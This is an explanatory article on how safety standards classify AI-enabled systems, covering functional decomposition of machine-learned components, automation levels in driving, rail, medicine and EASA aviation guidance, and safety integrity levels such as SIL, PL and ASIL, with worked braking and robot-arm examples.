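# Classifying AI-enabled systems under safety standards and dividing their functions into tasks

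## What does it mean to classify a system and break down its function?

Safety engineers and regulators sort systems into classes so that the effort spent showing a system is safe matches what could go wrong with it. Engineers also use functional decomposition, which means dividing a system's function into smaller tasks and assigning each to software, hardware or a person. Makers of cars, aircraft, trains, medical devices and industrial plant worked this way long before machine learning. They now apply both practices to systems whose behaviour comes partly from training data, for which some of the old assumptions no longer hold.

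### Hazard, risk and safety functions

Most of the vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the general standard on the safety of electrical and electronic control systems. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC reused its definitions in a technical report on AI, ISO/IEC TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical edition as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Harm is physical injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", so a safe system may still carry some risk.

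A hazard's risk depends partly on its severity and partly on whether the driver can counteract it. For example, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians in a driving simulator, and published its safety documentation and code. They identified two hazards, which are that the car may fail to brake for a pedestrian or may brake hard when none is there, which they call ghost braking. They rated the severity of a missed pedestrian as very high, but the driver can still brake. They rated ghost braking slightly less severe, though it can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance of counteracting it.

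A safety function is meant to reach or keep a safe state for a specific hazardous event. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) gives the emergency stop as an example. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on such functions working correctly. It is only a part because safety functions belong to the second of three steps that engineers follow under IEC 61508. They first try to design the hazard away, then add guards and protective devices, and finally inform the user.

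Khlaaf (2023) points out in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that doing a job well is different from being safe. An ordinary requirement for an automated car is that it gets into the correct lane before a turn. The corresponding safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement every time and still cause a crash.

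An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe under stated conditions of use. Adler and Kläs, writing for KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation, describe it as a hierarchy. For example, the claim that a product is safe rests on the electrical hazard being under control, which rests on the power cable being undamaged, which rests on adequate insulation. Any claim that engineers do not break down further needs direct evidence, such as a test result. The argument also includes assumptions, such as the user being experienced. Adler and Kläs recommend the method for technologies with little track record in safety-critical use, because engineers can fit the argument to the technology.

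Such arguments grow quickly. Borg and colleagues kept their operating domain, the conditions the system is designed for, as small as they could. It covered a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The argument for the learned part alone still required 34 documents, data sets and other items.

### The component, the AI system and the AI-enabled system

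People often use "the AI" to refer to different parts of a product. In the braking car, a radar first detects an object ahead, and a short program calculates the time to collision. If that time is under four seconds, a neural network searches the camera image for pedestrians, while another learned model checks whether the image resembles anything in the training data. Hand-written rules reject absurd results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. A final program sends the brake signal.

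The image-checking part, made up of the two learned models and the rules and code around them, is the ML component. An ML component is a bounded part of a system that contains a machine-learned model and its pre- and post-processing. Together with the radar calculation and the brake program, it forms an AI system, which is one or more models and all the input and output processing needed to perform an intended function. The whole car, including the brakes, the sensors and the driver, is the AI-enabled system. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) make the same distinction between an AI system and the engineered system around it in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*. In aviation, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, issued by the EU aviation safety agency (EASA) in March 2024, calls the component an "AI/ML constituent"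 and the whole an "AI-based system".

The boundary matters because the model's accuracy alone doesn't determine whether the car has an accident. If the network misses a pedestrian, an attentive driver may still stop in time. If the network detects the pedestrian but the brake signal arrives late, the car may still hit them.

### What a class records

A system's class can describe how a person and a machine share a task, as automation levels do. It can also reflect how bad a failure would be. Engineers usually express this as an integrity level, which sets how reliably a safety function must work and how rigorous its development must be. EASA uses both kinds of class. An aviation product gets an assurance level based on its criticality and a separate AI level based on whether the person or the machine makes and carries out decisions.

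Automation and danger need separate scales because a system can rank high on one and low on the other. A robot vacuum cleaner does its whole job unsupervised, which puts it near the top of any scale of automation, but its mistakes usually just leave some dirt behind. A failure in emergency braking can kill someone, yet NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road safety regulator, places emergency interventions at Level 0, the lowest, because the driver remains fully responsible and the system acts only for a moment. Borg and colleagues put their braking system at Level 1, whereas SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the source of the scale, excludes emergency braking because the intervention is momentary. None of these classifications measures how dangerous it would be to miss a pedestrian.

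The risk from an AI component should be judged by what would happen if it failed while the other protections still worked, and the usage levels in TR 5469 sort AI technology by how closely it is tied to a safety function. Flehmig and colleagues, for example, designed an AI system for ships taking on compressed hydrogen. It forecasts how leaking gas will spread in a confined space and shows the forecast to operators, who decide what to do. Automation is low, but the hazard is grave because hydrogen ignites very easily and burns over a wide range of concentrations. However, an independent emergency shutdown closes the valves once the gas reaches its lower flammability limit, whatever the forecast, so a wrong forecast adds much less danger than the hazard alone would suggest.

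In road vehicles, a system's integrity level determines how rigorous its analysis, design and verification must be, according to *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026). EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, wants the effort to match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI. An AI tool may need no formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but it does need qualification if staff rely on that output unchecked in safety-related work. The authority similarly has to choose between reviewing the evidence itself and calling for an independent assessment. A system's class can also determine whether it is accepted at all. In its 2024 guidance, EASA said it would initially accept no ML component containing items at the two highest development assurance levels for aircraft.

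### Why engineers divide a function

The top safety requirement for the simulated car is that it brakes if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A programmer cannot build this in one piece, and a failed test of the whole would not show which part to repair, so Borg and colleagues split it into tasks. The ML component must identify pedestrians whenever the radar program reports a time to collision under four seconds, which covers the "if", and reject false alarms from input that does not resemble the training data, which covers the "only if". Ordinary code calculates the time to collision and sends the brake signal.

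Tasks of this size can have numerical requirements. For example, the component must miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image. It must also process ten images a second. An engineer can test whether the component meets each requirement, assign the work to someone, and trace a failure back to the task that produced it. A later section gives the steps for dividing a whole application into tasks like these.

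Conventional software allows the division to go further, down to single functions and lines of code, each with a written reason for being there. With a learned model, the division mostly stops at the edge of the component. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) attribute this to the fact that a classical program's behaviour comes essentially from its instructions, while an ML component's comes essentially from data. In the terms of TR 5469, the selection of training data, together with the loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce), replaces the formal specification. An engineer therefore cannot trace a particular behaviour to an individual statement.

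One requirement for the braking car is that the component must identify pedestrians irrespective of their appearance. No one wrote down what a pedestrian looks like, and probably no one could, so the example images show it instead. The requirement on false alarms explicitly refers to the training data, which makes the data set part of the specification.

With a trained network, engineers also lose the ability to fix one fault at a time. In conventional safety software, they usually design the measures against different risks so that they don't interfere with each other, then check each one separately. Suppose a braking system often misses people carrying umbrellas, and the developers add a few thousand umbrella images and retrain. Retraining may fix that fault, but it changes the same parameters that handle everything else, so performance on children or cyclists may shift. TR 5469 treats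 this non-separability as a distinct problem. Testing is also harder, because a trained network's structure doesn't match the structure of the problem the way a program's usually does.

How much of this applies depends on the model. The existing standards still work where engineers can read and verify the learned parameters, as they may with a simple linear function. EASA says only that learned behaviour "may be difficult to describe fully" by passing requirements down from system to parts. It is difficult to do so for the neural networks that process camera images.

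### Random and systematic faults

A fault is an abnormal condition that may lead to a failure, in which a part no longer does what it should. Random hardware faults have physical causes such as wear or radiation. Nobody can predict when a given part will break, but a manufacturer can measure how often parts of that type break, and designers can work with that rate. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) places a light detector's loss of sensitivity in this group. Systematic faults, such as a firmware crash, have a definite cause in the design, manufacturing, procedures or documentation, and only a change there removes them. Replacing a unit with another of the same design doesn't help, because the new unit has the same fault.

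Safety engineering focused on random faults when safety functions consisted of hardware alone, and shifted towards systematic faults as software took over those functions. The computer that runs a neural network can still fail at random, but the network's own mistakes are systematic. If a fixed model misclassifies an image, it will normally misclassify that image again, in every car that carries the same version. Correcting the mistake requires different data, different training or a different design.

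Tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, suggest what such an error looks like on the road. For *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 car models at a dummy at 40 km/h in the dark, 167 times in all. The Honda and the Mazda slowed in some runs when the dummy wore plain black clothes, but never when it wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, however bright the street lighting. Each condition had few runs, and the cause is unknown. Kidd and Spivey suspect either insufficient hardware or detection algorithms that are too brittle. Fixing either would require a design change, so the fault looks systematic, though nobody has shown that a learned model caused it.

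The miss rates that developers report for learned models, such as the 7% above, depend on the mix of scenes in the test, although they look just like hardware failure rates. In IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the Honda's average speed reduction for a dummy in white was zero on an unlit road and 95% with modest street lighting. An average over those conditions would be a poor guide to a road with different lighting. Khlaaf argues on related grounds that techniques built for random part failures do not suit ML models. TR 5469 does not quite rule this out, describing the extension of random hardware failure statistics to an uncertain environment as a relatively novel approach. That approach may prove useful, but it would need good evidence that the test scenes match the scenes in use.

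Some safety analyses already separate random hardware failures from insufficient performance of a learned component. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) gives them separate entries in its fault tree, a diagram of the ways an emergency braking system can fail. Among road-vehicle standards, ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, both random and systematic, while ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the conditions they meet. A model that misses a pedestrian in unusual clothing will often fall under ISO 21448. This error is closer to a systematic fault than to a worn-out part, because it too is remedied by changing the design or the conditions of use.

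## How do standards rank systems by how much of the work the machine does?

A mistake by a learned component does less harm when someone is watching and can step in. Automation levels indicate whether a system is designed to rely on such a person. The levels come from research on human operators, and each industry has adapted them to its own work.

### Ten levels and four functions

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT published the best-known early scale in a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. In the wording that later researchers use, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3 and a single recommendation at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 up, the computer acts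 without asking. It always reports what it did at level 7, reports only on request at level 8, and decides whether to report at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

All ten levels describe who takes part in making a single decision, so some systems don't fit any of them. The hydrogen system described earlier, for example, forecasts how leaking gas will spread but doesn't propose any action. It gives more help than level 1 allows but doesn't offer the options that define level 2.

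*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions, modelled on the stages by which people process information. As EASA summarises them, information acquisition means sensing and registering data, and information analysis covers working memory and inference. Decision-making means selecting from alternatives, and action implementation means carrying out the choice. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, from low to high.

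A system then has four values instead of one. The hydrogen forecaster rates high on acquisition and analysis, and at the lowest level on decision-making and action. The emergency shutdown beside it does hardly any analysis, since it only compares a gas reading with a threshold, but it decides and acts alone. Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model as a design aid. The designer picks a degree of automation for each function and considers how it affects the operator's workload, awareness, vigilance and skill. The designer then considers the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action.

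Standards bodies mostly went back to a single number, probably because a single number is easier to write into a rule or a contract.

### The driving levels as a procedure

SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued its levels of driving automation in 2014 as a recommended practice called J3016. SAE and ISO now publish technically equivalent versions, and their use is voluntary. An engineer assigns one of six levels to a feature of a car, such as automated parking, by answering a series of questions.

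The "dynamic driving task", or driving task for short, is what a driver does from moment to moment in traffic. It includes steering and controlling speed, watching for objects and events and responding to them (which SAE calls "object and event detection and response"), planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. It excludes choosing a destination or route.

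The fallback is the response when something the feature needs breaks, or when the car leaves the feature's operating domain. A person may resume driving. Otherwise the person or the system has to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. SAE treats driving and fallback as separate abilities because a system can have the first without the second. In one of its examples, a feature drives through motorway traffic jams on its own but cannot get past a crash scene, so it prompts the person to take over.

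SAE International set out the questions in a flow chart for designers:

1. Does the feature continuously control steering or speed in response to objects or events? If not, it is Level 0.
2. Does it control both? If not, it is Level 1.
3. Does the driver have to supervise it in normal operation? If so, it is Level 2.
4. Does it rely on the driver to take over when it is not operating normally? If so, it is Level 3.
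5. Does it have a limited scope of operation? If so, it is Level 4. If not, it is Level 5.

Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car ahead but does not steer, so it is Level 1. A motorway feature that also keeps the car in its lane is Level 2 if the driver has to supervise. A traffic-jam feature that needs no supervision but relies on the person to take over when it reaches its limits is Level 3. A driverless taxi that works only in one city centre, and parks itself if something breaks, is Level 4. It would be Level 5 only if it were not restricted to certain places or conditions.

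The third question separates driver support from what SAE calls an automated driving system. A Level 2 feature detects only what it needs to steer and control speed, and the driver has to notice everything else. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task while it is on.

At Level 3, the person may stop watching the road but has to remain ready to drive. After asking the person to take over, the system has to keep driving for at least several seconds. If a radar sensor fails, for example, the car slows down and continues while the person takes over. The system may not make a request when a tyre bursts, and SAE expects the person to feel the change in handling and respond. Some Level 3 features can pull over by themselves when there is a clear hard shoulder, but they are still Level 3 if they cannot reach a safe stop in every situation that demands one. A Level 4 system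 has to be able to reach a safe stop in all of those situations, and its designers may even prevent a passenger from taking over if they think this reduces the risk of a crash.

It is less clear what counts as a safe stop. For a Level 4 system, SAE accepts that the minimal risk condition may be a stop in the current lane. When a Level 3 user fails to respond for a long time, the vehicle may also stop in its lane, but SAE calls this a "failure mitigation strategy" and attributes it to the vehicle, not the driving system. Other road users would see the same stationary car in both cases. A post published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) discusses the ambiguity of the minimal risk condition and describes the levels as widely miscited.

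SAE levels apply to individual features, so one car can have features at several levels. On one trip, a driver might use Level 1 cruise control on a main road, a Level 3 feature in a motorway jam and Level 4 parking at the end. The level at any moment is that of the feature in use. SAE does not assign a level to emergency braking, but it would be at level 7 or above on Sheridan and Verplank's scale because it brakes without the driver's approval.

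SAE's 2021 edition, which added terms and clarified others that readers often misunderstood, remains in force. In September 2026 the British Standards Institution's catalogue still listed it as current, though under review. SAE and ISO began work in August 2023 on a successor, which they plan to issue as a technical specification.

### Trains, medical equipment and AI in general

Urban railways use grades of automation, set out in the international standard IEC 62290-1. The standard lists the jobs in running a train and shows, for each grade, whether staff or the system does each one. At grade 0 the driver runs the train on sight. At grade 1 the driver accelerates and brakes, while a protection system guards against collisions and excessive speed. At grade 2 the system drives between stations, and a driver in the cab watches the track, handles the doors and starts the train. At grade 3 there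 is no driver, but an attendant on board handles doors and emergencies, as on London's Docklands Light Railway. At grade 4 the train needs no staff on board, as on line 14 of the Paris Metro.

The railway table makes it easier than the driving levels do to see which job passes from a person to the machine between two grades. The railway grades also have no counterpart to the Level 3 driver, who may look away but must take over within seconds. A metro train can usually stop where it is, on a track closed to other traffic, so designers rarely need a person to take over a moving train.

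For medical electrical equipment, the technical report IEC TR 60601-4-1 (2017) describes a "degree of autonomy". It divides a clinical function into four parts (monitoring, generating options, selecting one and executing it) and sets out ten steps from full manual operation to full autonomy. The four parts are similar to those of Parasuraman and colleagues, but the report separates generating options from selecting one, so it distinguishes a device that proposes three doses from one that picks a dose.

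A surgical robot that only reproduces the surgeon's hand movements ranks near the bottom despite its sophistication, because it executes the work but doesn't generate or select options. An insulin pump that reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the dose itself performs all four functions for that part of the treatment. If the patient has to enter each meal, the patient still does some of the monitoring, and the pump's overall rank depends on how broadly the manufacturer defines the clinical function.

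ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), the international vocabulary for AI, has a table meant for any application. Its levels 0 to 5 have names close to SAE's:

| Level | Name | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | The operator fully controls the system |
| 1 | Assistance | The system assists the operator |
| 2 | Partial automation | Some sub-functions run automatically under outside control |
| 3 | Conditional automation | The system performs specific work continuously, with someone or something ready to take over |
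| 4 | High automation | The system performs parts of its mission without outside intervention |
| 5 | Full automation | The system performs its whole mission without outside intervention |
| 6 | Autonomy | The system can change its own goals or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight |

Only level 6 counts as autonomy in this table. A driverless taxi doesn't reach it, because the operator sets its goals and decides where it may run. SAE similarly deprecates the terms "autonomous" and "self-driving", whereas the medical report applies "degree of autonomy" even to equipment that a clinician fully controls. The general table is also less helpful than J3016 in hard cases. For example, an engineer has to define the "mission" before choosing between levels 4 and 5, and a broad definition gives a lower level. A later section covers other scales that researchers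 have proposed for AI agents.

### EASA's levels for aviation

EASA built its AI levels on the four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues. It also drew on a European research project, HARVIS, which had distinguished between automation that supports a person in an action and automation that performs the action. EASA then added a measure of authority, which it defines as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval. The EASA guidance of March 2024 gives these levels:

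| AI level | What the AI-based system does | User's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Supports the acquisition or analysis of information | Full |
| 1B, human assistance | Supports decision-making | Full |
| 2A, human-AI cooperation | Takes directed decisions and acts automatically | Full |
| 2B, human-AI collaboration | Decides and acts automatically under supervision | Partial |
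| 3A, safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts automatically, with a user who can override it for safety or security | Limited, upon alerting |
| 3B, non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts automatically with no user involved | Not applicable |

At 2A, where the user directs the system, the user can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. At 2B, the user can still intervene in every action, but the system takes some decisions relatively independently, and the user and the system share an awareness of the situation. At 3A, the user oversees the operation and can override selected decisions and actions when safety or security requires it. The user may also resume partial or full authority, depending on what happens and how the operator has planned the operation.

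In EASA's examples, a system that sorts incoming information or predicts a value is 1A, and it becomes 1B once it helps the user choose between courses of action, even if there are only two. A system that suggests a radio frequency for the pilot to confirm or change is 1B. A system remains 1B if it shows only some of the possible options, although leaving an option out can steer the pilot's choice. By this test, the cockpit software that Kairós Aeroespacial presented at an EASA event in September 2026 would probably be 1B. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, it helps crews organise information and compare options while the pilot decides.

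A system moves from 1B to 2A when it carries out decisions automatically. One example is a system that continues or breaks off the approach at the height where a pilot must commit to a landing, though the pilot can overrule it. EASA also puts an assistant at 2A if it sets up the aircraft for landing after the pilot has decided to land. The 2B example is a virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew. It talks with the pilot in natural language, works toward the same goals and can redistribute tasks during the flight. At 3A, one operator might supervise a fleet of drones and end the flight of a single drone after an alert. A 3B system differs from a 3A system in that no user is present.

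In EASA's overview, the user carries out all actions at Level 1, but its detailed instructions allow automatic action at that level and treat it as irrelevant to the classification. In both, a Level 1 system makes no decisions. An applicant whose system acts automatically on a human decision will still struggle to tell from the text whether it belongs at Level 1 or 2A. EASA's general rule for doubtful cases is to assume the higher level, which here is 2A.

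Only systems that contain a machine-learned model get an AI level. An autopilot made entirely of conventional software has none, however much of the flying it does. The applicant considers the high-level tasks that the user and system share, because dividing the system into small functions first can make the level too high. If several levels apply, the system gets the highest one. That level stays fixed and helps determine which of EASA's objectives the developer has to meet.

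The same level number means different things in different industries. A person at SAE Level 3 must be ready to drive. A grade 3 train has no driver, but an attendant is on board. The user at EASA's Level 3A steps in only when alerted.

### From guidance to proposed rules

The 2024 guidance was not binding and gave objectives only for Levels 1 and 2. It was followed by an EASA rulemaking task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, whose terms of reference name the guidance as its basis. EASA published the task's first proposal, notice of proposed amendment (NPA) 2025-07, for comment on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, responding to the requirements of the EU AI Act.

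Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal again covers assistance at Level 1 and human-AI teamwork at Level 2. The specifications are general, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect them to the rules for particular parts of aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, EASA explained that it classifies AI systems by their level of authority and treats safety impact as an additional criterion. This preserves the central idea of the 2024 scheme. EASA also said it would not allow systems in certified environments to keep learning during operation.

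There is no final text yet. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb reported that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its guidance in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to Level 3, where the user may be remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge.

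*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a post on mefby's personal blog, summarises the opening chapters of the draft. According to the post, EASA distinguishes two ways of overseeing a Level 3 system: remote oversight, in which a person intervenes when the system raises an alert, and delegated oversight, in which an independent technical system emulates a watchful human. EASA intends both to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires effective human oversight. It will have to explain how a machine can provide human oversight, since the article refers to oversight by natural persons.

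The draft also adds a Level 0, according to the same blog. EASA's September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities calls it "non-decisional information automation", in which AI gathers and analyses information with no direct user contact and no link to decision-making. The paper attributes all four levels to the agency's May 2023 Roadmap, but the March 2024 guidance counted only three levels in that roadmap and began at 1A, so Level 0 looks like a later addition.

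The new level covers systems that work in the background, which fit awkwardly into the 2024 scheme because it defined every level up to 3A by what the user could do. The condition about decisions will need careful reading, because a model that cleans up sensor data may never send anything directly to a pilot, yet its output may feed an alarm to which the pilot responds. If "no link" includes indirect links, few useful systems on an aircraft will qualify. SAE's Level 0 is different, since it applies to cars with no sustained automation.

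### What the levels leave out

SAE defines automation levels by the role that the design gives each party, not by what that party actually does or how well the system works. A driver who ignores the road while using cruise control is still the driver in SAE's terms. Two cars can both be Level 2 even if one quickly detects that its driver has stopped paying attention and the other never does. J3016 doesn't count occasional lapses caused by the limits of a Level 1 or 2 design as system failures, as long as the feature can otherwise keep doing its part. A lane-centring feature that now and then loses a faded lane marking may therefore be working as classified, though the driver still needs to know about such lapses.

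SAE's defenders reply that the levels were never meant to do this. In the SAE International interview *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), a member of the J3016 team compared the document to a constitution, which the team wanted to keep general so that other SAE groups could write more specific definitions consistent with it. EASA likewise pairs its AI level with a separate measure of criticality. The September 2026 EASA paper warns that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. A level can identify which role to examine, but evidence of how well people perform it has to come from elsewhere.

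This defence works for engineers who read the whole document but less well for everyone else, as *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) found in studying how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use J3016. The paper found a gap between how clear the scheme is and what its audiences understand, and another between the topics it covers and what those audiences need. The levels reach the public through the media and influence which cars people buy. A buyer could easily assume that Level 3 is safer than Level 2, though nothing in the definition supports this.

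Critics also object that a single level doesn't show which work the machine does. The US Defense Science Board, an advisory committee to the Pentagon, recommended in 2012 that the military stop using levels of autonomy and look at how people and machines share particular functions. EASA's level 2A, for example, includes both the assistant that sets up the aircraft after the pilot has decided to land and the system that itself decides whether to land. The two are far apart on decision-making in the four-function model, and they can fail differently because only the second can make a bad decision about landing. EASA also classifies a system by the highest level any of its functions reaches, so a system that mostly displays information has the same level as a full virtual co-pilot if one of its functions reaches 2B.

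Some experimental evidence supports keeping levels anyway. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues found that as the degree of automation rose, people did better in routine operation and had less to do, but coped worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. EASA's boundary between 1A and 1B is in roughly the same place, so it probably corresponds to a real change in risk for the user. The result is less informative about the finer divisions higher up, such as the one between 2A and 2B.

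Control can also shift while a system is in use. A virtual co-pilot at 2B might fly one approach itself and only advise on the next, but its AI level stays the same. EASA acknowledges this and contrasts its fixed level with automation scales whose levels change between phases of an operation. It fixed the level because developers have to know which objectives apply before they build the system, and it based the level on the system's highest capability to be cautious. That reasoning suits a design rule, but accident investigators need to know who was in control at the time, which the AI level doesn't show. EASA's guidance covers this separately, through data recording for investigations.

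SAE's levels reflect some of these shifts, because they depend on which feature is in use. They don't reflect changes that happen while one feature is in use, such as when a driver supervises carefully for ten minutes and then looks at a phone. A scale that tracked the driver's attention second by second would describe the situation better, but a regulator could hardly use it to approve a design.

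The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has a different objection to EASA's scheme. It wants humans to remain the only decision-makers, and it told Halldale that regulators should avoid frameworks that could appear to grant AI systems operational authority, "even limited", in safety-critical settings. It therefore objects to 2B and everything above it. EASA replies that it has deliberately set limits, including an initial cap on how critical the AI systems may be. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, said in the same article that EASA expected no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035 and none at 3B before 2050. The pilots have reason to object now because a class for shared authority, though it doesn't approve any system, gives manufacturers a way to apply for approval.

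Kim and colleagues want SAE to update J3016, but conclude that it is hard to propose a clearly better taxonomy. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for the standard's tenth anniversary, describes how J3016 began as a common technical vocabulary and later grew to recognise the human roles in automated driving. A table of functions like the one for railways would address much of the criticism that the levels hide differences. However, it would be much harder to use in advertising than the levels are, and harder to apply to cars than to metro trains, because cars meet far more varied situations.

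## How do safety standards decide how strict the requirements must be?

Safety standards use integrity levels to grade how much harm a failure could do, which an automation level doesn't show. Engineers work out the integrity level before designing the system. They estimate how often a hazardous event would happen without the safety function and how bad it would be, then compare that risk with the risk they can accept. The safety function has to reduce the risk by at least the difference. Because the function can fail too, developers have to take more care over it where its failure would mean a higher risk, according to lecture slides from the University of Bremen.

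### The four levels of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a text for engineering students in Norway, gives two sets of failure targets. A function that acts less than once a year on average, such as the emergency shutdown of a plant, has a target for the probability that it fails when needed. A function that acts more often, or all the time, has a target for dangerous failures per hour.

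| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The two columns are equivalent at about one demand a year. A year has roughly 10,000 hours, so a function that faces one demand a year and fails on one demand in ten has a dangerous failure about once every 100,000 hours. One failure in ten demands and one in 100,000 hours are both at the least strict end of SIL 1 in their columns.

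Suppose the pressure in a reactor rises dangerously once a year, and the shutdown function fails one time in 200 when it is needed. That failure rate is within SIL 2, and the accident should happen about once in 200 years instead of every year. Engineers call the 200 a risk reduction factor.

A function with a target weaker than SIL 1 falls outside the scale. If the target is stricter than SIL 4, the designers usually go back and change the plant. Some industries also rule out SIL 4 because they think nobody can realistically build and run such a function. Many railway signalling functions do meet SIL 4, since railways have few other protections that could provide part of the risk reduction.

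### Walking through a risk graph

A risk graph can be used to assign a level to a hazard. It is a tree of questions with a level at the end of each branch. The four questions in IEC 61508's example graph cover the consequences, how often people are exposed, whether they could avoid the harm, and how likely the unwanted event is. ISO 13849, a standard for machinery, has a simpler graph with three questions and two possible answers to each. It leads to one of five performance levels (PLs), from a to e, with e the strictest.

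Take a robot arm in a packing cell that has to stop when a person steps inside:

1. Would the injury be slight, or serious and permanent? The arm can crush a hand, so it is serious.
2. Are people exposed seldom or often? A worker clears jams every few minutes, so it is often.
3. Could the worker get out of the way? The arm moves too fast.

These answers lead to PL e, which means fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour and roughly corresponds to SIL 3. If the designers slow the arm down enough for the worker to step back, the third answer changes and the stop function needs only PL d, roughly SIL 2. If workers also enter only a few times a year, PL c is enough.

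A single answer can therefore change the failure target tenfold, and the answers depend on judgement. For example, two competent teams could disagree about whether a worker can dodge the arm. Standards let national rules and industry practice settle some of these cases in advance, which is why Lundteigen calls the approach risk-informed rather than purely risk-based.

Machine builders may also choose IEC 62061, which uses SILs up to SIL 3. Lundteigen says the two standards overlap because ISO 13849 was already in wide use when IEC 62061 appeared.

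### Road vehicles and aircraft

ISO 26262 has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, with D the strictest. To choose a level, engineers consider a malfunction in a particular driving situation and rate severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, where death is likely or survival uncertain. Exposure runs from E0 to E4, where E4 means the situation takes up more than a tenth of driving time. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means fewer than 90% of the drivers or other people involved could avoid the harm.

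A table in the standard converts the ratings into a level. Adding the three digits gives the same result: 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. If the sum is below 7 or any rating is zero, the manufacturer's ordinary quality management is enough.

Suppose a false alarm makes the simulated car described earlier brake hard for no reason, known as ghost braking, while another car follows close behind. The people in either car could suffer severe injuries but would probably survive, so the severity rating is S2. Cars follow each other closely for much of the time, so exposure is E4. Neither driver can do much about the braking, so controllability is C3. The ratings add up to 9, which makes preventing ghost braking an ASIL C requirement. An analyst who thinks deaths are likely would choose S3 and arrive at ASIL D. If the designers limit false braking to a short, gentle pulse, the ratings might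 fall to S1 and C2, and the requirement to ASIL A.

Missing a pedestrian is more severe, at S3, but it can still get a lower level. On a rural road with few people on foot, exposure might be E2, and most drivers would brake on their own, so controllability is C2. The sum is 7, or ASIL A. This result depends on the assumption that the driver is watching, which becomes weaker the better the system seems to work.

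In aviation, the strictness of the requirements depends more on the worst outcome. Engineers classify each failure condition by its effect on the aircraft, the crew and the passengers, and the class sets the development assurance level (DAL). Level A is for catastrophic failures, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for those with no effect on safety. Engineers don't rate exposure separately, and they count the crew's ability to cope as part of the effect.

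| Scheme | Levels, from least to most strict | What sets the level | Failure target at the strictest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, general | SIL 1 to 4 | Consequences, exposure, avoidance, likelihood | Under 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| ISO 13849, machinery | PL a to e | Severity, exposure, avoidance | Under 10⁻⁷ per hour |
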